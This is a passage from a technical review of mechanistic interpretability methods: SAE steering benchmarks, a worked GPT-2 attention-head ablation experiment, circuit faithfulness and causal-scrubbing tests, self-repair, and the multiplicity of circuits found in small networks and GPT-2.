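A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later experiment with the same scoring. When an "alcohol" feature was amplified and the model was asked for "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer was rated 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

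The next table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, including a later rerun by Arad and colleagues. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

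| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts. They averaged 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while counting words scored 0.914. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose to 0.917, but their average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor choice for steering a model toward that concept.

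Arad and colleagues built on this distinction by choosing features for their effect on the output. They report a nearly threefold improvement, but at layer 31 about three quarters of that improvement appeared in their rerun before they filtered out any features. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain this part of the improvement. They took the other methods' scores from the original paper, so nobody knows whether a rerun would have raised those too. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all 500.

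Jørgensen and Hansen took tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", looked for SAE features that were active on posts with each tag, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original paper, but not as well as prompting. The result held in a layer they had not used to develop the method. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach.

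The two follow-up studies changed several things at once, and the evidence that each change mattered varies:

| Change | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|
| Choosing features by output score | Raised the SAE score in Arad and colleagues' rerun at both layers, but made only a modest difference for Jørgensen and Hansen |
| Choosing features that match human tags | The chosen features beat random ones even with the original automatic labels |
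| Using simpler concepts | Prompting improved too, which suggests that the new concepts were easier |
| Using sparser SAEs | Made little difference |
| Choosing a strength for each feature | Jørgensen and Hansen present this as new, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen one for each concept |

The choice of features and concepts contributed most to reversing the result. Wu and colleagues measured how well an SAE could steer towards each concept on a fixed list, and acknowledged that poor automatic labels partly explained the low scores. The later studies measured how well the best features steer towards concepts that suit them. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things, so the later results can't overturn the earlier one. There is also no reliable way yet to pick the best features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found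 that, across several tasks, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim being tested. A paper that proposes SAEs as a practical way to control a model has to compare them with prompting. For the claim that a feature's direction carries a concept, random directions of the same length are a more relevant comparison. In either case, a fair test fixes the list of concepts in advance and reruns every method on the same instructions with the same judge. It also either counts a concept with no usable feature as a failure or drops it for all methods.

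## One experiment worked through: which attention heads support copying

Most of the controls above fit into one small experiment. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small to find which ones help the model repeat a list of words. The run takes about 200 seconds on a computer without a graphics card. When Huang reran it, the result files matched the originals exactly except for the time stamp.

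### The task and the split

Each prompt lists four common English words and then repeats the first three, as in "apple river chair stone. apple river chair". The right continuation is "stone". Every word is a single token, and no word occurs twice in the list. An induction head could solve this task by looking up the word that followed the first "chair" and copying it after the second.

Huang generated 200 of these prompts and, before measuring any head, split them into a discovery half for choosing heads and a held-out half for testing the choice. Huang used another 200 prompts, all simple sums such as "Q: 7+12=", to check whether ablating the chosen heads impairs copying in particular or damages the model in general. These sums played no part in choosing the heads.

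Huang set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, averaged over the prompts. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats, so a fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Huang chose as candidates the five heads whose zeroing caused the largest falls on the discovery half.

### Where to put the zero

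Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever a chosen part of the model computes and can change that part's input or output. While auditing an existing program, Huang found a hook that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output. This was the wrong place because the block had already mixed its heads together by then.

An attention block joins the results of its heads into one long list and multiplies the list by an output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own part of the matrix and adding the products.

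Take a block with two heads, each of which produces a single number. Head A produces 2 and head B produces 1. The output matrix turns these into two output numbers:

first output = A + 2B = 4

second output = 3A − B = 5

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of head A | 2 | 6 |
| Contribution of head B | 2 | −1 |
| Intact block | 4 | 5 |
| Head A set to zero before mixing | 2 | −1 |
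| First output set to zero after mixing | 0 | 5 |

Setting A to zero before mixing leaves exactly head B's contribution. Zeroing the first output instead removes part of each head's contribution and leaves most of head A's.

In GPT-2 small, each block has 12 attention heads that produce 64 numbers each, or 768 in total, and the output matrix turns these into another 768 numbers. A program can cut either list into 12 slices of 64 without raising an error, but only the slices of the first list belong to individual heads. The two lists don't have to be the same length in every model, and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explicitly avoids assuming that they are. It zeroes each head's result before the output matrix, and does so at every token because later layers can also use what a head wrote at earlier tokens. This matters on a copying task because some of the useful computation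 may happen at tokens before the last.

Huang ran both versions on the discovery half. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong hook correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The wrong hook still changed the model's output and produced a ranking, so nothing in its results would have alerted a researcher to the mistake.

A short test can catch this error. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the list that enters the output matrix and leaves the rest unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output.

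### When accuracy can't move

GPT-2 small copied correctly on 199 of the 200 word lists (99.5%) but got none of the 200 sums right. An answer counted as correct only if the right token was the model's top choice. Because the score on the sums was already zero, no ablation could lower it, which is known as a floor effect.

Accuracy had plenty of room to fall on copying, but near the ceiling it can stay the same even when the model becomes much less confident. The intact model's average log-probability for the right word was −0.83 nats, a typical probability of 44%. A fall of 0.412 nats, the average for Huang's five heads on the held-out half, would lower this to 29%. As long as every other word stays below 29%, the model still gives the right answer and accuracy doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of the opposite error, in which many components contribute but accuracy may show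 an effect only for the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold.

Log-probability avoids both problems here because it has no floor. The average for the sums was −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.06%, and an ablation could lower it further. Log-probability has a ceiling, though, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the right word leads its only serious rival by 10 logits and an ablation removes 2 of them, the log-probability falls by 0.0003 nats. If the two words had started level, the same 2-logit drop would have lowered it by 1.43 nats. At 44%, the copying task is far enough from the ceiling for log-probability to work well, but a logit difference would be safer on a task that is very easy for the model.

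### Five chosen heads against five random ones

The candidates were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. On the held-out prompts, ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang resampled the prompts 2,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474.

As a control, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from all 144. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and the middle 90% of the sets lay between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets matched the candidates' layers, with three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. These averaged 0.051 nats, so depth explains little of the candidates' effect. The layer-matched sets excluded the candidates, which would have raised the control scores. Neither control needed more model runs, because Huang had already measured every head and only had to average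 different groups of five.

None of the random sets matched the candidates. The *p*-value comes from the same formula as in the test against random networks, with *B* draws of which *k* do at least as well as the candidates:

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1) = (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001

The formula follows from counting ranks. If the choice of heads carried no information about the held-out prompts, the candidates and the 1,000 random sets would rank in random order, and the candidates would come first once in 1,001 times. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the more obvious *k*/*B* is wrong. That formula gives zero whenever no random set does as well as the candidates, and a *p*-value of zero passes any threshold. In the paper's genetics example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. About 30 genes will get a *p*-value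 of zero even if none matters, and no correction for multiple tests will remove them.

A *p*-value of 0.001 is the lowest that 1,000 draws can give, and here it was close to guaranteed because the ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). If the five best heads on one half are also the five best on the other, no different set of five can beat them. The test does rule out luck as the reason the candidates came top, but the rank correlation had already made that unlikely. The size of the candidates' effect is more informative, at about 14 times the average for random heads and 8 times the average for heads from the same layers.

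### Copying or general damage

Ablating a head could lower the copying score because the head helps the model copy, or because ablation disrupts whatever the model is doing. Huang therefore subtracted each candidate's effect on the sums from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats, so ablating a candidate also lowered the score on the sums by an average of 0.273 nats, about two thirds as much as on copying.

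Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, with the middle 90% between −0.130 and 0.163. The candidates' difference of 0.139 lies inside that range. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 did at least as well as the candidates, giving a *p*-value of 0.078.

Huang then reran the procedure once with 500 prompts per task, and had committed in advance to reporting the result. The candidates' advantage over both kinds of random set persisted, again with *p* = 0.001. The difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and its *p*-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim that these heads are specific to copying in GPT-2 small.

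The sums are an awkward comparison, though. The model never gets them right, so a lower log-probability may only mean that it is less likely to write a number after an equals sign. The same change in logit also has a different effect on the two tasks. Taking 0.5 off the right answer's logit lowers its log-probability by about 0.31 nats when its probability is 44%, but by the full 0.5 when its probability is 0.06%. This makes heads look less specific to copying than they are. The random sets have the same bias, which limits its effect on the *p*-value. A better second task would be one that the model can do, with a similar starting probability.

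### The repeat on DistilGPT2

Huang ran the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model (6 layers, 72 heads) trained to imitate GPT-2. The table compares this run with the original run of 200 prompts per task.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the wrong hook and the correct one | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Heads in both top fives | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
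| Accuracy on sums | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect of the chosen heads on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads' effect on copying minus effect on sums | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| *p*-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The hook error and the advantage over random heads both recurred in DistilGPT2, but the near-ceiling accuracy did not. The chosen heads also mattered much more for copying than for sums in DistilGPT2, so the method can produce evidence of specificity even though it did not in GPT-2 small. Only head 7 in layer 0 was chosen in both models, and Huang treats the second run as support for the procedure, not as evidence that the models share a copying circuit. The two models are also closely related, so the repeat provides little evidence about other architectures.

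### What the five heads might be doing

Huang ranks causal claims on a ladder of five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The GPT-2 small result reaches the third rung, intervention effect. Ablating these heads reliably harms copying, but the experiment doesn't show what they compute.

Huang's five candidates are probably not induction heads. An induction head relies on information written by a head in an earlier layer, and three of the five are in the first layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) identified GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads by where they attend. These are in layers 5, 6 and 7, and none is among Huang's candidates. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Replacing the outputs of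 all five induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 0.5%.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Huang's ranking missed these heads. Huang's prompts are much shorter. Huang also ablated one head at a time (the reported 0.412 nats is an average of five separate ablations), so an induction head would look unimportant if the others could compensate for its loss. This compensation can be strong. In GPT-2 Medium, even ablating the top five induction heads together removed only 4.7% of the advantage in Wang's test.

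Setting head outputs to zero is another possible cause, since later layers may rely on a head's average output. If first-layer heads have large average outputs, zeroing them could disrupt many tasks at once, which would fit the losses on the sums. Huang lists zero ablation as a limitation and didn't test an alternative.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can decide whether an experiment finds an effect at all. The forum post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that zeroing one head in Gemma 2 2B cut the activity of an SAE feature for repeated words by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average raised it by 7%. The post's code attaches its hook to the output of the whole attention block, so the hook's placement needs checking before anyone relies on either figure.

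Huang also used only one random split of the prompts and one off-target task. The experiment runs in a few minutes, so anyone could repeat it with other splits, with each ablated head's output set to its average instead of zero, and with all five heads ablated together. If the first-layer heads dropped out of the top five when average outputs were used, that would suggest zero ablation had exaggerated their importance.

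## Testing a proposed circuit against its rivals

Huang's experiment supports a claim about five heads that each help with copying. Researchers who propose a circuit make a bigger claim, that a particular set of components and connections carries out a behaviour and the rest of the model contributes little to it. They test this by running the circuit with everything else ablated, and by removing parts of the circuit. Several well-known circuits have failed stricter versions of these tests, and very different circuits in the same model can pass the same test.

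### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. In the formulas below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, and C is the circuit, run with everything outside it ablated.

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model. A common formula measures both from the same starting point, the model with everything ablated:

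faithfulness = (F(C) − F(everything ablated)) / (F(M) − F(everything ablated))

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3 in the circuit and −1 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues got their 87% from a simpler formula, F(C) / F(M), which would give 3 / 4 = 0.75 here.

The target score is 1, and scores above 1 aren't better. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models process temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48. At 3.48, the circuit's effect was about three and a half times the full model's, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

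Completeness tests whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses. For every set K of the circuit's components, this difference should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and either can do the whole task. A researcher finds only A:

| | Circuit (A only) | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4 | 4 |
| A removed | 0 | 4 |

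The circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing A from both reveals that something is missing.

Minimality tests whether each component *v* is needed. For at least one set K, removing *v* as well should make a large difference:

minimality score = |F(C without K and *v*) − F(C without K)|

The set K matters because one component can back up another. If the circuit contains A and its backup B, removing A alone leaves the logit difference at 4, but removing A after B lowers it to 0.

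Every component of the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores. But Wang and colleagues also searched for the worst subsets, and the results showed that the circuit leaves out something important. They found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

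Testing faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse circuit. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the published circuit was off by 0.46. But the simpler version did worse on completeness, even when the sets of heads to remove were chosen at random.

### Causal scrubbing

A published circuit usually comes with an explanation of what each part computes, which the three tests above don't check. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test in 2022. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which activations represent which features, then replaces every activation with one that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

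Suppose a model receives three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the results, and component C doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works as follows:

1. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
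2. Replace B's activation with its activation on another input whose second number is above 3.
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on any input at all.
4. Make all these replacements in the same run, and repeat with many random inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The score is 100% if the loss (the model's average error) stays the same, and 0% if it rises to the level that randomly shuffled labels would give.

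Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of performance, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more activations to be replaced, which gives it more chances to fail, so a vague hypothesis can outscore a detailed one that is closer to the truth.

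The test also showed that the standard account of induction heads is incomplete. In the simple version of that account, the head looks up the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. This version recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by allowing the head to compare three consecutive tokens and to use information from several other pathways.

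A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component represents. It can also give too high a score to a hypothesis that ignores components that make the correct answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that it was moderately annoying to implement and made explanations look bad because, he thought, they were unimpressive. The results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test.

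### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept published circuits fixed and changed only how they tested them. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

Circuit tests differ in whether they ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. The IOI circuit specifies edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes. Their test therefore left intact every connection between two heads in the circuit, including those that are not among the circuit's specified edges.

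| Change to the IOI test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from random other prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
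| Test only sentences that name the repeated person first | Higher than for sentences that name the other person first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The version of the test that best matches the published circuit ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues found concerning.

The last row of the table concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither result shows that the circuit fails to match the model on both prompts. On the real IOI prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference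 is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The choice of replacement values can also determine whether a circuit appears to work. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays scored 0% when the replacement values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values carried the wrong sport into the answer. Using averages for all the replacement values instead gave about 33%, the same as guessing. The original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

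Sometimes the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a model compiled with Tracr from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. The circuit needs this connection if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation replaces it with its value from another prompt, which preserves the information. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same type of ablation as the search.

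Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. A circuit for "output a name, and choose the right one" calls for zero ablation, while a circuit for "given that a name comes next, choose the right one" calls for replacing activations with their averages over prompts with other names. If a claim specifies edges or token positions, the test should ablate at that level.

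### Which known circuits pass

The scores above don't come with a threshold for success. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied one by turning the criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
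- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score on a prompt should tell you nothing about the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher added to the circuit.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Those four include the greater-than circuit, which performs the task with years described earlier, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

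| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The Tracr results are a useful positive control. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no significant problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real problems. The induction and docstring circuits also come from toy models.

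The IOI circuit's failure on minimality is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could remove other heads before testing each one. Shi and colleagues tested edges one at a time, so an edge with a backup could look unnecessary. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

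The circuits did much better against random rivals. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model.

In the damage test, Shi and colleagues surprisingly found that when they inserted values from matched prompts, ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This matches Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that the other heads push towards the wrong name once the circuit stops working. A large drop after ablating a circuit therefore partly reflects how the rest of the model then changes the output.

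### Important components that look idle

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a case of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. A model trained this way could learn to cope with missing components.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer (the layer's direct effect), and compared this with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. If later layers depended on the ablated one, the fall should have been at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention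 layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less after ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

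Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the head's contribution. In practice, the amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablation raises the scaling by 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, which hides more than half of the head's contribution.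 Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, scaling rose on 91% of tokens when they inserted values from other text and on 100% when they set the head to zero.

A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers can also measure the component's direct effect, but this misses components that work by passing information to later ones. Another check is joint ablation, in which researchers ablate components separately and then together. The table gives hypothetical drops in the logit difference for three kinds of relationship between components.

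| Relationship between A and B | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each backs up the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B only passes on what A computes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers can rarely test every combination. They can instead ablate one component, see which later components' direct effects grow, and ablate those together with it. Because ablating more components usually does more damage, they can compare the result with ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers.

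### How many circuits can pass

Backups make a circuit hard to find, but there may also be no single circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as:

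- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

An explanation of the network has to specify which logical operations it uses and where. Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read the units in each of these circuits as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

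The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places in total. The same problem arises with flexible alignment maps, but this test was stricter because the researchers matched units to simple true-or-false values.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training networks to compute more operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, so the counts exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, though the two algorithms for XOR do differ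 substantially.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained a search method to find a small set of edges that could do the IOI task with all other edges set to zero. Then they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing those edges.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
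| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in at least one of them, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 90% overlapped by 5% to 11%. Across 20 searches on the IOI task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

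Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. The table gives a reason to doubt that they are all active. Circuit B could do the task alone, but removing circuit A reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges it shares with circuit A are essential, or the remaining edges outside circuit B overwhelm its answer. In both cases, accuracy in isolation is poor evidence that the intact model runs two independent mechanisms.

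Their smallest circuit raises a similar doubt. It has three edges, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in normal use. With its other inputs set to zero, the head has nothing to direct its attention, so it probably attends to every token equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", and so favour the right name. If so, the ablation created a shortcut that the intact model doesn't use.

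The same three edges show why joint ablation is needed. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Ordinary backup doesn't easily explain this, because the edges form a single chain, and removing one should break it.

### The dispute over group composition

Different research teams have also proposed rival explanations. The best-known case concerns small networks trained on group composition, the task of combining two operations into one. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same result as one of those 120. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the one that matches their combined result.

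Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the networks learn such matrices, multiply them and pick the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product. Their evidence came from patterns in the weights and logits, and from ablations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of task and reported a different algorithm, based on cosets. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. If the first shuffle is in that set and the second moves the third card to the bottom, the combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom. A network can find the answer by combining many such facts. Stander and colleagues also reverse-engineered trained networks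 and tested their account with interventions.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. The simplest matrix for a shuffle is a grid of zeros and ones, where each entry shows whether a given card moves to a given place. Each entry therefore also tests whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. As a result, a network that uses cosets will show traces of matrices in its weights, and vice versa.

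*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu et al., 2025) combined parts of both accounts and described structure that both teams had missed. It also set a harder test by turning each explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Its explanation gave useful guarantees for many networks, while the earlier ones did not. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes the two earlier accounts as both partly correct, but impossible to compare directly because the experiments used different methods.

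### One explanation or several

Stricter criteria may help researchers choose between rival explanations. The group composition case is encouraging because a harder test separated explanations that had each seemed well supported. Choosing the smallest circuit is unlikely to be enough. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states, with a justification for anything it leaves out.

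Chen and colleagues' data suggest that stricter criteria can make the circuits found more alike. They tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When they had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. They suggest that the extra overlap comes from edges that maintain the output in general and have little to do with the task. Even so, some of the apparent freedom to choose between different circuits arose because the first goal was easy to meet.

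The other response is to accept a set of equally good explanations and judge them by their use. Physicists already do this with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute over distributed alignment search (DAS) this way, since its developers defended the method partly by arguing that its explanations still predict and control the model. Chen and colleagues think circuits remain informative as long as researchers describe each one as a possible mechanism and not as *the* mechanism.

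The second response is reasonable only for explanations that agree on everything a researcher can test, and many rivals probably don't. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that the model would make more errors if both names occurred twice. They tested this by adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again before the one in which John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, it should do no better than chance when both names occur twice, while the full model still prefers the right name about 77% of the time. Researchers could easily check whether that circuit is a real rival by running it on those sentences.

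## Measuring how much a discovered circuit varies

Chen and colleagues found different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by penalising their search for reusing edges. An ordinary search can also return different circuits from the same model when a researcher changes the prompts or a setting. If a paper reports only one of these circuits, readers can't tell how much the others differ from it.

### Circuit discovery as an estimate

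Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Automatic methods usually produce it in three steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, by how much the output changes when that edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages.

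A tiny difference in edge scores can change which edges are selected for the circuit. Suppose edges A and B have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit can include only one of them. If each edge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, an average over 100 prompts has a typical error of 0.05. B will score higher than A in about 39% of datasets, assuming the two errors are independent. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 0.2%.

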